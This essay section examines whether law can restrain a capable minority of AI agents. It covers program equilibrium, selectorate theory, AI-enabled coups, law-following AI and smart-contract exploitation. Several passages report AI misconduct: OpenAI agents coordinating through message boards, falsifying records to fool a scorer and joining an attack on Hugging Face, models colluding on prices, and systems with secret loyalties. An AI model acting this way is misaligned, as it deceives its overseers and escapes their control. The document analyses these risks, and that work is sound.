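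Hanson's argument assumes that punishing plotters discourages later ones. OpenAI's agents had already been leaving messages for one another in June. The traffic caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, and a system change on 6 July wiped the messages. By 8 July, new agents had set up another message board without being recruited, because they had similar dispositions and faced similar tasks. Deleting the members of a plot does little good if the operator starts more copies of the same program under the same conditions.

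The incident was not an attempt to overthrow anyone. Greenblatt adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained records that agents had falsified in small tests of ways to fool the scorer. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. They did not study whether the agents in the incident would have done something worse in other circumstances.

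### Collusion in experiments

Experiments can vary one condition at a time. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues had language models act as sellers in a simulated market, where they could secretly cooperate against the buyers. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Some models colluded more readily than others, and oversight and pressure from a superior both affected the amount of collusion.

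Models have also proposed collusion without anyone suggesting it. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while running a simulated vending-machine business, had organised its competitors to set common prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

Fixing prices is easier than overthrowing a law. Every seller profits at once, and a seller who refuses does not have to fight the rest. These results show that models can find partners and agree on terms, and that a shared channel helps, but not whether the agreement would hold if informing were more profitable than colluding, which is the condition human law is meant to create.

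### Promises between programs that read each other's code

In the coalition model, weak agents refuse to join an alliance because their partners cannot commit to sparing them afterwards, but programs may be able to make such a commitment.

Suppose two programs each choose whether to keep a pact or break it. Each gets 3 points if both keep it and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that program gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each program scores higher by breaking the pact, whatever the other does, so two selfish players who cannot bind themselves will both break it. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes a version in which each program can read the other's text before acting. Each owner can then submit a program that keeps the pact if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise breaks it. Two such programs keep the pact and get 3 points each. An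 owner who submits anything else against this program gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch.

The rule is fragile, because one extra comma would end the cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that keeps the pact outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent. The rest of the time it runs a simulation of the other program playing against it and does whatever the other does there. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, until one of the simulated programs keeps the pact outright. This takes 20 steps on average, and the answer then passes back up the chain, so both programs always keep the pact. A program that always broke it would get

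0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2,

which is much worse than 3.

A society could use such programs to support law. Each member would run code that defends anyone under attack, on condition that the others run code that does the same, so nobody would have to guess whether their neighbours would help. The 37 losers in the coalition model would have the binding promise they lacked, provided that the other 63 agreed to it before anyone organised against them.

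Plotters could use the same method. A human conspirator has to trust people who would profit by betraying him, but programs could show one another that they would not betray the plot. Humans would be at a disadvantage both in upholding the law and in plotting against it, because they have no code that others can read. They could have programs make agreements for them, but would then depend on those programs.

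Today's AI models do not meet the theory's conditions. Reading a model's weights does not usually reveal what it will do, although exact copies can confirm that they are identical. Simulation is more promising, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being simulated. A program must also prove that the code it displays is the code it runs, and that its owner will not replace it later. Language models can already write simple programs for games of this kind. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested them in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), some of the programs cooperated and others used deceptive strategies.

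### Whether abler agents would want law

Programs that could bind themselves in this way might have little use for a law shared with humans. In a 2024 lecture at the University of Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, Vincent Chiao of the University of Toronto argued that the value of law depends on what people are like. They can remember and process only so much, are prone to bias and favouritism, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers without general rules. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. Advanced AI might also help humans manage without general rules, and law would then lose value as other technologies took over its functions.

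Part of the need for law does not depend on those limits. Two agents with perfect memories and no favouritism may still want the same hardware, and each may fear that the other will take it, so they need protection for the same reason people do. Hanson's argument would be threatened by a technology that protected the machines from each other but did not protect humans. The machines could then do without courts, and humans would lose the benefit of a law that stronger parties also needed.

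Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful about existing institutions in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). They examine whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy depends on conditions that advanced AI would remove. They conclude that most of the arguments survive and some become stronger. For example, being able to vote out a bad ruler matters more if rulers live much longer.

Goldstein and Salib take their argument about commitment from a model by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can offer them money, but the poor know that the payments may stop once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise credible, because the rich cannot easily take the vote back. Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that future states might have nothing to fear from revolt. They reply that new weapons may make ordinary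 citizens more dangerous, and that AI agents with goals of their own may threaten rulers even if humans cannot. The second reply offers humans little comfort, because a ruler who feared his AI agents would have a reason to share wealth with them, but not with people who posed no threat.

They also answer the fear that AI could let one institution fix its values permanently. That would require an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and they point out that none has ever existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights all make such an institution less likely. They also see no obvious reason why the members of a free society would agree to create it. This is a good reply to the idea that everyone might consent, but it applies less to a group that uses copies to gain power before the others can respond.

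Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may need radical changes. Markets could include AI agents with goals of their own if the law gave them rights and duties, but elections would face the mass copying of voters that worried Shulman and Bostrom. They suggest limiting copying, capping the AIs' total share of the vote, or excluding AIs that merely serve a particular person, and they would put many of these rules in a constitution. A cap or an exclusion would treat humans and machines as separate classes of citizen, and the machines might use such a clear line to decide where to stop defending the law.

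## Rulers' need for helpers

Someone who overthrows the law still has to govern. He needs soldiers to control the streets, clerks to pay the soldiers, and workers whose output he can tax. Any of these people can refuse orders, strike, leak his plans or desert, so he can lose power even if nobody organises a force to defeat him.

Étienne de La Boétie wrote *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* around 1550, when he was a French law student. In it he asks how one man can oppress a million. He argues that a tyrant has two eyes and two hands like anyone else, so his subjects must be lending him the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. He tells them, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," and says they don't need to attack him.

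He also tries to explain why people go on serving. Those born under a tyrant are used to him, and many people profit from his rule. He describes a chain in which five or six favourites influence the tyrant, 600 people profit under them, and 6,000 below them run the provinces and the finances. This chain protects a tyrant better than his guards do, but it also endangers him, since the closest favourites of ancient tyrants commonly killed them. La Boétie thinks people lose nothing by refusing to serve, but this is true only if nearly everyone refuses at once, and each person has to guess what the others will do, as officers do in a coup.

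Two centuries later, Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers depend on opinion because the governed always have more force. People obey because they think the government is useful, has a right to power, or protects rightful property. Fear cannot be the foundation of a ruler's power, because his own physical strength does not reach far and he needs authority over some people before he can frighten the rest. Hume says that even a sultan of Egypt, who could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, had to lead his Mamluks by their opinion, and the Mamluks' murder of their sultan in 1250 supports this claim.

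Opinion also limits what a ruler can do with his power. Hume observes elsewhere that a sultan could take any individual's life but could not impose new taxes, while a French king could tax as he pleased but would find it dangerous to threaten individuals' lives and fortunes.

Hume's argument depends on the limited physical strength of a single person. Someone who could direct ten thousand armed machines from a keyboard could exert force far beyond the reach of his own body, and he would not need a good reputation among the machines unless they could refuse his orders.

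### How many supporters a leader needs

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors turned the idea of a chain of helpers into a formal theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their selectorate theory uses two quantities. The *selectorate*, S, is the set of people who have a say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition*, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a state with rigged elections, millions may vote, but the leader may need the support of only a thousand generals and party bosses.

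A leader can pay his supporters individually or provide public goods, such as roads and honest courts, that benefit everyone. Suppose he has 1 million units to spend. The numbers below are invented. In the last row, which goes beyond the original theory, software has replaced all but ten of the thousand supporters.

| Government | Selectorate (S) | Winning coalition (W) | Possible payment per supporter | W/S |
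|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 10 million | 5 million | 0.2 | 50% |
| Military junta | 40 | 20 | 50,000 | 50% |
| One-party state | 10 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| Automated one-party state | 10 million | 10 | 100,000 | 0.0001% |

If a democratic leader divided the money among his supporters, each would get almost nothing, so he does better to spend it on public goods. A one-party leader can make a thousand people rich and neglect everyone else.

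The ratio W/S affects loyalty. A rival who takes over can choose his coalition from the whole selectorate, so a supporter who helps him has only about a W/S chance of keeping a place. In the one-party state, a general who expects 1,000 units a year for ten years would give up 10,000 units for an expected return of 1. The rival would have to pay him nearly 10,000 in advance. In the junta, half the possible supporters are in the coalition, so changing sides is much less risky. The theory therefore predicts that leaders are safest, and govern worst, when they need few supporters and can choose them from many people.

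Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that countries with larger winning coalitions provide more public goods. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in 2008 that the team's statistical method led it to credit coalition size with effects that might come from other features of democracy. The team accepted the criticism of the method, ran new tests and reported the predicted effect on 28 of 31 measures. But nobody can observe coalition size directly, so the team estimated it from features such as open competition for office, which are hard to separate from democracy itself.

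### Refusal in Germany and Myanmar

In March 1920, soldiers opposed to Germany's new republic occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, chancellor. The regular army would not fight them, and the elected government fled. But millions of workers joined a general strike, stopping Berlin's trains and cutting off its gas and water. Senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He resigned after about four days. The soldiers had either supported him or stood aside, but he could not replace the clerks and workers quickly enough.

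After the army seized the government of Myanmar in February 2021, hundreds of thousands of state employees also refused to work, including doctors, teachers and railway staff. The generals dismissed and arrested many of them. Thousands of soldiers and police deserted, but most units kept obeying orders, and natural gas exports still brought in foreign money. The strikes did not remove the generals from government, though armed resistance later took much of the country from them.

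These cases differ in many ways, but they suggest that the number of people who refuse matters less than whether the ruler can do without them. Myanmar's generals could leave schools closed for months, but they could not have stayed in power for a week without soldiers.

### When programs do the helpers' work

*Liberty by Design*, an online book about governing a society run by machines, describes implicit guardrails that automation would remove: employees refuse unethical tasks, whistleblowers expose abuses, and most soldiers, it claims, would never fire on civilians. The claim about soldiers is too hopeful. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other units carried out the order and killed hundreds of people or more. Rulers can already replace a few people who refuse, and software could let them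 replace nearly everyone.

In selectorate theory, a program that obeys whoever has the password is equipment rather than a member of the winning coalition, so the coalition shrinks with each human the program replaces. The ten remaining supporters in the table should be extremely loyal, because a rival could find substitutes among ten million people. But under the theory's assumptions, a disloyal supporter needs a rival to follow. If one of the ten holds the only administrator account for the army, he can take power himself.

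If a program can refuse orders, copying makes its refusal much more powerful than a person's. A ruler with 1,000 police officers has to replace 100 people if 10 per cent of them refuse an order. If the police are instead 1,000 copies of one program that all respond alike, either all obey or all refuse, so he could lose the whole force at once.

### Gradual Disempowerment

States may stop needing people without anyone planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for people matters more than it seems, because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need them.

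A modern state needs its citizens' taxes, so it has a reason to educate them and let them prosper. It needs them as soldiers and police, so it cannot mistreat their families too badly, and they can refuse some orders. It needs officials and judges, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. If AI systems produced most of the wealth, policed the streets and interpreted the law, the state would lose these reasons to care what citizens wanted. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing laws meant.

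People as a whole could lose influence even if no AI system sought power and every system followed its instructions correctly. A company that insists on human supervision may lose to one that does not, and a government may automate its army because its rivals are doing so. People might grow richer at first, but if AI activity later drove up the prices of land and energy, they might be unable to afford necessities.

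One objection is that institutions can correct each other. If workers lose their wages, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this moves the problem to the state. Citizens would depend on it for money when it no longer relied on their taxes and so had less reason to listen to them.

Their main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Researchers disagree about how far oil causes bad government. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that resource wealth did not generally lead to dictatorship. Other researchers reply that oil has protected dictators since about the 1970s, when many governments took ownership of it from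 foreign companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. Institutions can therefore outlast some of the need that helped to create them, although Norway still needs human soldiers, officials and workers.

States also support many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. Voting and compassion probably explain much of this. So do self-interest and family ties, because most people have elderly relatives and expect to grow old themselves. These motives might survive automation, but they protect people only while those in power share them or must answer to voters who do.

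Being needed does not guarantee good treatment either, because it gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold what the ruler wants. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that governments often expanded primary schooling to teach obedience after internal conflicts.

### The Intelligence Curse

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments and companies now spend money on people because educated, healthy and free people produce more. If AI produced more for the same money, the powerful would have less reason to pay for schools or tolerate opposition. The essays compare this to the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse institutions.

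They also take an example of ancient warfare from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate everyone else. Once smiths learned to work iron, states could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the elite, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

AI will resemble bronze if an effective system needs a data centre that only a few governments and companies can afford, and will be closer to iron if people can run comparable systems on cheap hardware. But cheap access alone would not restore ordinary people's bargaining power, because those who owned more hardware could still run more copies.

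Drago and Laine do not treat the outcome as fixed by economic incentives, since culture and existing institutions resist those incentives and people can choose which technologies to build. They favour tools that keep people economically useful over tools that replace them. But states compete, and one that protects its human workers may fall behind one that doesn't.

### Coups with AI helpers

A sudden seizure of power is a different danger. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take control of a state. Even dictators now rely on others, and the paper describes three ways AI could change this.

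A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with systems openly loyal to him. This might begin with ordinary efficiency improvements, and courts and legislators might not object until too few humans remained in the chain of command to stop him.

A developer could instead build secret loyalties into systems that seem to serve everyone. The army might test and buy such a system without discovering that it would obey the developer in a crisis. If AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The developer would not need to corrupt the whole army, because some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the remaining forces stayed out.

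The third danger is exclusive access. If one company's best system were far ahead of all others, the company's leaders might use it to plan strategy, break into military computers or design weapons. Copying the system would give them a large expert staff that nobody outside the company could hire or even talk to.

All three are forecasts, and no one has yet carried out such a coup. They would require AI systems much more dependable than today's, and the first would also require governments to hand over a great deal of authority. As defences, Davidson and his co-authors propose that governments avoid relying on a single supplier, that auditors search for secret loyalties, and that several parties share control of military systems.

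### Who would be in charge

In these coups, a few humans rule and the AI systems are their helpers. The humans don't have to be a capable minority, since they may have only a password or an office. A capable minority of AI systems acting for themselves would not need to recruit a dictator, but they would lack the offices, property and legal authority that human plotters often start with.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that a human who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily use other humans to control it at the same time. AI systems with aims of their own might then keep the power for themselves, as the Mamluks did. A would-be dictator who worries about this has a reason to keep some human officers, who could still refuse his orders.

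### AI staff that refuse unlawful orders

Software helpers need not be more obedient than human ones. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that will break the law for its user. It proposes that the law should require AI agents in important posts, especially in government, to refuse illegal orders. These agents would serve their employers loyally only within the limits of the law.

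Fear of prison or of having to pay damages gives human officials a reason to refuse illegal orders, but AI agents have no such fear. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who insulted a guard. The prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. In the United States, he could sue a human warden but not an AI one, because an AI is not a "person" in law. In some states he could not sue the state either, so if the AI deceived the medical staff, he might have nobody to sue.

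Banning AI from government would avoid the problem, but O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a general ban is wise, because it would sacrifice better public services, foreign rivals might not follow it, and officials may need AI to supervise other AI. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to verify, before giving an AI agent any power, that it will obey the law even when someone tells it not to.

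If this worked, it could be a stronger check than human conscience. All the copies would refuse together, without having to persuade each other or risk their families' safety, so a dictator could not divide the police force of 1,000 copies. But someone who could retrain the copies could remove the refusal from all of them at once, which is much easier than purging a human officer corps.

The evidence that developers can achieve this is mixed. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that existing systems can already read laws written in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability, and that companies already instruct their agents to obey the law. But a system that understands a law may not obey it. In experiments that Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025, people told either a human or a language model to cheat for them. The models were far more likely than the humans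 to carry out fully dishonest instructions, and added safeguards reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Those models are now old, and cheating for small sums is very different from helping with a coup. But in July 2026, newer agents at OpenAI joined the attack on Hugging Face without being ordered to, even though they recognised that it was unethical.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons, but doubts that developers can make them obey reliably. An agent might follow the law during testing and break it when supervision is weaker. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise discussions among more than forty scholars, who did not try to reach a consensus. Law-following AI is still a research programme, and nobody has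 shown that it would stop a determined head of state.

Its other weakness is that rulers can change the law. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. An agent that obeyed every valid statute would then have carried out his decrees. Designers could tell it to put constitutional rights above ordinary laws, but they would have to decide who interprets the constitution after a ruler has replaced the judges.

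### Physical work and legal recognition

People may also keep some bargaining power because machines need them. Drago and Laine expect a shortage of capable robots to slow the transformation of the physical world, even if AI does office work well. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, compared with more than 3 billion human workers, and most of those robots do narrow, repetitive jobs. Data centres need people to build them, repair them and supply their electricity, so for now AI systems would soon stop running if they antagonised all humans.

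This is good evidence that the dependence exists now, but weak evidence about how long it will last, because AI could speed up the design of robots. Seizing power also takes far fewer machines than running an economy. A ruler with enough armed drones could force people to maintain the drones, and AI systems could pay workers who never learned whom they were serving. Workers can use their leverage only if they know what is happening and can stop work together, as the Germans did in 1920.

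AI systems also lack legal recognition. They cannot hold public office or own property, so they must act through a person or a company to rent hardware or buy a factory. Banks and land registries can refuse them, as the German central bank refused Kapp. But this barrier may be easy to get around. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might already allow software to control a company with no human members, although other scholars disagree. A system could also find a person willing to sign for it. The barrier also does not stop human plotters who command AI, because they already have legal standing.

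## Rules enforced by program code

When a bank clerk refuses to open an account for an AI system, the clerk is applying a rule that the bank's computer could apply on its own. The main difference would be timing. Suppose a law forbids a city treasurer to pay out more than $10,000 without a colleague's signature. She can still make the payment, and she will be punished only if an auditor notices, a prosecutor brings a case and a court convicts her. If the payment system requires the second signature, it checks her request against a list of permissions and blocks the payment when the signature is missing.

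The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, calls the internet's software and hardware a regulator. The early internet carried data without checking what it contained or who had sent it. This let information out of Bosnia and East Timor and made it hard for the German government to stop Nazi propaganda, though no legislature had voted for either result.

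Lessig argued that this freedom depended on code, which people write and can rewrite, although some people thought it was part of the internet's nature. He also argued that small design choices matter. For example, someone who proves her age with a driving licence also reveals her name and address. A digital certificate could confirm only that she is an adult, or it could reveal everything about her. Programmers will choose the private version only if customers or the law give them a reason to. Lessig wanted citizens to share in such choices, because otherwise programmers and companies would make them alone. He therefore meant his phrase "code is law" as a warning, though some blockchain users later took it as a promise.

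### Keys and ways round the locks

A permission, like the pass-code to a nuclear arsenal, is granted power. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* describes a world that powerful people have reshaped and filled with locks to which they are the key. Intelligence gives a different advantage, the ability to gain privileges that nobody meant to grant. Security engineers call this privilege escalation, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were doing it. A reader of the essay connected the idea with capability-based security, in which a program can do only what its digital keys allow, and can share those keys but not forge new ones.

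The essay suggests that a sufficiently superior intelligence could gain enormous power in one jump. But it gives no example of an individual who has done so since people set up systems of privilege. Such jumps may also become harder as more of the world's wealth sits behind well-made locks. If so, the power of a capable minority in a software society would depend heavily on how good the locks are.

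### Why code can be stricter than officials

A human guard may get tired, take bribes, do favours for friends or give in to threats. A program applies the same checks to every request, so it makes no exceptions, even when one would be merciful. If a hospital's records system admits only a patient's own doctor, it will shut out an emergency doctor who finds the patient unconscious. Many hospitals therefore include an override that lets any doctor in and records who used it. Each override helps with cases the designers did not foresee, but also gives attackers another possible way in.

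Programmers can also prove some things about code that nobody could prove about an official. A test shows only how a program behaves on the inputs that someone tried. In a formal proof, engineers write down in mathematical logic what the program must do, and a computer checks every step of an argument that the code does it for all possible inputs. For the treasurer's payment system, one requirement might be:

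for every payment p above $10,000, if the system makes p, then two different officials have signed p.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, for which an Australian team completed such a proof in 2009. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. There is good evidence that such proofs work. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported more than 300 errors in compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. One of the compilers they tested, CompCert, had a proof covering its central parts. The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing it and found no case in which those parts translated code wrongly, although they did find errors in parts that the proof did not cover.

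A proof can still rest on a false assumption about the hardware or about neighbouring programs. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found that false assumptions had caused 16 bugs in three systems with formal proofs. The requirement may also be incomplete. The payment system could satisfy the formula above while letting the treasurer split $50,000 into six smaller payments. Most software is far larger than seL4 and has no proof, though AI systems that write proofs could make them much easier to produce.

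### One flaw among a thousand components

An attacker may need only one mistake. Suppose that a system has 1,000 components, that each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and that any such flaw lets the attacker in. The chance of at least one flaw is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

To bring this down to 1 per cent, the builders would have to make each component about a hundred times more reliable.

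The arrangement of the components matters as much as their quality. If an attacker has to get past two independent barriers, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If all 1,000 components are copies of one program, the chance that a flaw exists falls to 0.1 per cent, but that flaw would let the attacker into every component at once. One corrupt clerk in a bureaucracy of a thousand does less damage, because he can usually misuse only his own office and has to act in person each time.

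### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain. It raised more than $150 million in May 2016 and was meant to show what Ethereum could do (Morris, 2016, *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*). Its terms stated that the code was the whole agreement and that any description in English was merely educational.

Members could leave by splitting off into a "child" fund with their share of the money. On 17 June 2016, someone used the splitting function to collect the same share repeatedly, and took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, or roughly a third of the fund. The mistake in the code was of a known kind, and the designer of the programming language had reviewed the code. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, announced the attack while it was still going on (*CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, 2016). He said that Ethereum itself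 was safe and advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into one such program until they had better tools, including formal proof.

It was not obvious that anyone had broken a rule. *Ethereum* (nettime's substance investor, 2016) forwarded to a mailing list a letter signed "The Attacker", which thanked The DAO for its reward and quoted the terms to argue that the money was rightfully the writer's. Nobody has proved who wrote the letter, and David Gerard, in *The DAO*, thinks it was probably a joke. But the blog post *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (Hacking, Distributed, 2016) made much the same argument seriously. Nobody had written a separate specification of what the fund should do, so there was no standard by which to call this use of it wrong. If the attacker had lost money by mistake, the developers would have kept it. Most investors nevertheless thought they had been robbed,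 which suggests that they had relied on an understanding that the code did not contain.

The victims also had time, because the code kept the money in the child fund for at least 27 days. Friendly programmers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining money to safety. Buterin proposed a software change that would freeze the stolen ether, but the developers dropped it after researchers found that it would let attackers clog the network. The remaining option was a *hard fork*, a change to Ethereum's own rules that would move the money.

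The Ethereum Foundation, which paid for much of the development, said it could not decide this alone. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, announced that a vote on a website would determine the default setting in the main Ethereum program. The site weighted each vote by the voter's ether holdings. Most of the votes supported the fork, but the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether. The result was not binding, since anyone who ran the program could change the setting.

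On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether into a recovery program, where members could exchange every 100 of their tokens for one ether. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85 per cent of miners, who run the computers that add entries to the ledger, had adopted the change. The rest continued the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the coins. IEEE Spectrum reported at first that no major exchange was trading the old ledger's currency, but one started trading it within days.

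Opponents said that reversing even a crime would destroy the point of a blockchain. According to Fortune (2016), they also complained that influential supporters of the fork had their own money in The DAO. Ethereum Classic still calls the vote "highly questionable". The objection is serious, because a majority that can take back stolen money can also take money from someone who has done nothing wrong. Vice quoted Buterin as saying that future incidents would not all lead to another fork, but that depended entirely on the habits and interests of the people running the computers.

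The attacker understood the code better than its developers did but still lost most of the gain, because a coalition outside the code was stronger. The coalition took weeks to form, and it succeeded only because the code happened to hold the money where the coalition could reach it. The Beanstalk thief, who used borrowed votes, completed the theft in a single transaction, which left no time for a coalition to form. In a software society, programs would run the computers that keep the ledger, so a victim could recover stolen money only if enough of those programs sided with the victim.

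### AI agents that find and repair flaws

Smart contracts, which are programs like The DAO, are useful for measuring AI agents because a researcher can copy a blockchain as it was on a past date and count how much an agent would have stolen. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in 2025 for 405 contracts that thieves had robbed. To rule out memorised answers, they looked separately at 34 thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. Three models together reproduced 19 of these (56 per cent), taking a simulated $4.6 million. Models from a year earlier had managed 2 per cent. Two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the money, so the growth in successes is a better measure of the agents' improvement than the rapid growth in dollars.

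All of those contracts had known victims. In a harder test, two agents searched 2,849 recent contracts in which no flaws were known, and each found two. One agent's search cost $3,476, and exploiting the flaws it found would have earned $3,694. A real thief used one of these flaws four days after the agents found it.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reported that its model GPT-5.3-Codex could exploit 71 per cent of a set of flaws drawn mostly from open code-auditing competitions, compared with 33.3 per cent for a model about six months older. Agents were worse at finding and repairing flaws, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, though the launch figures it gives differ slightly from OpenAI's. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that at least four of the flaws rated severe could not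 be exploited in practice.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 thefts that took place after every tested model was released. The best agent found 65 per cent of the flaws, but none of 110 attempts produced a working theft. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), published in June, presented tests based on 541 past thefts.

| Source | Flaws found (best agent) | Flaws exploited (best agent) | Flaws repaired (best agent) |
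|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on EVMbench | 45.6% | 72% | 41.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | 65% | 0% | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

The results on exploitation probably differ partly because the agents received different amounts of help. Huang and colleagues told their agents the flaw's location and type, and gave partial credit for taking some of the money. Peng and colleagues gave no hints and required a complete, profitable theft. Each test covers only models available at the time, and stronger models have since been released.

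Defence is hard because a repair has to stop the attack and still let ordinary customers use the contract. The repairs by GPT-5.5, the model with the best overall results, stopped 47.9 per cent of attacks, but fewer than half of those repairs also kept everything else working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped 98.9 per cent of attacks but kept the contract working in only 1.1 per cent of cases. Of the 541 contracts, 388 lacked the mechanism that lets an owner replace the code after launch, so their owners could not have applied even a perfect repair.

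Ordinary software is easier to change. In August 2025, DARPA, a US military research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs. Together, the finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced repairs for 11 of them.

### Whether growing ability favours attack or defence

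Suppose that a program has ten flaws. A defender searches first and repairs what it finds, then an attacker of equal ability searches what is left. If each has a chance q of finding any given flaw, independently of the other, the chance that the attacker gets in is

1 − [1 − q(1 − q)]¹⁰.

If only half of the defender's repairs work, (1 − q) becomes (1 − q/2).

| Chance of finding each flaw (q) | Attacker gets in if every repair works | Attacker gets in if half the repairs work |
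|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 86% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9% | 99.9% |

In the model, when every repair works, growing ability helps the attacker at first and then the defender, who eventually leaves almost no flaws to find. If half the repairs fail, it helps only the attacker. The model understates how well a defender would do using the same AI system as the attacker, because the two would tend to find the same flaws. In other ways it overstates how well defenders would do, since old code may have no one to maintain it and new code brings new flaws.

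A capable minority would break the assumption that attacker and defender are equally able. If the attacker finds 99 per cent of flaws and the defender finds 50 per cent, the attacker gets in 99.9 per cent of the time even when every repair works. So the defender's access to systems as able as the attacker's matters more than the general level of ability.

Present evidence suggests that as agents become more capable, attackers of smart contracts benefit more than defenders, because agents exploit flaws more often than they repair them and many contracts cannot be changed. For software with an active maintainer, the DARPA results give some reason to expect that defenders will gain in the long run, if maintainers get the best tools early and install the repairs.

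### Power from running the server

Anyone who can change the code to repair it can also make it worse. A society therefore has to choose between accepting rules that nobody can repair and giving somebody the power to rewrite them. Whoever has that power has administrator control and does not need to find a flaw in the rules to get around them.

In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, the media scholar Nathan Schneider writes that most online communities, from large platforms to small group chats, concentrate power in a few people who answer to nobody. He calls this implicit feudalism and attributes it partly to the expertise needed to run a server. The people who run servers, and those who employ them, have been able to claim a lot of power, and they designed groups with ranked permissions like those on a computer. A group's founder can usually remove any member, however able, but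 the members usually cannot remove the founder.

Technical skill helped these people get their position, but the position then protects them from members with more skill. Even a community that governs itself depends on them. Schneider belongs to Social.coop, a social-media server whose members make decisions democratically and expect a technical team to carry them out, but sometimes the team does so very slowly or not at all.

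In 2014, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill used the records of 683 wikis to test the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that even democratic organisations come under the control of a small group. As a wiki grew, it became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing ones did more of the work on its internal policies and undid more edits by experienced contributors. Shaw and Hill did not measure ability, and some of those edits may have been bad. But experienced contributors are probably among the more able, and the administrators could overrule them because of the office they held.

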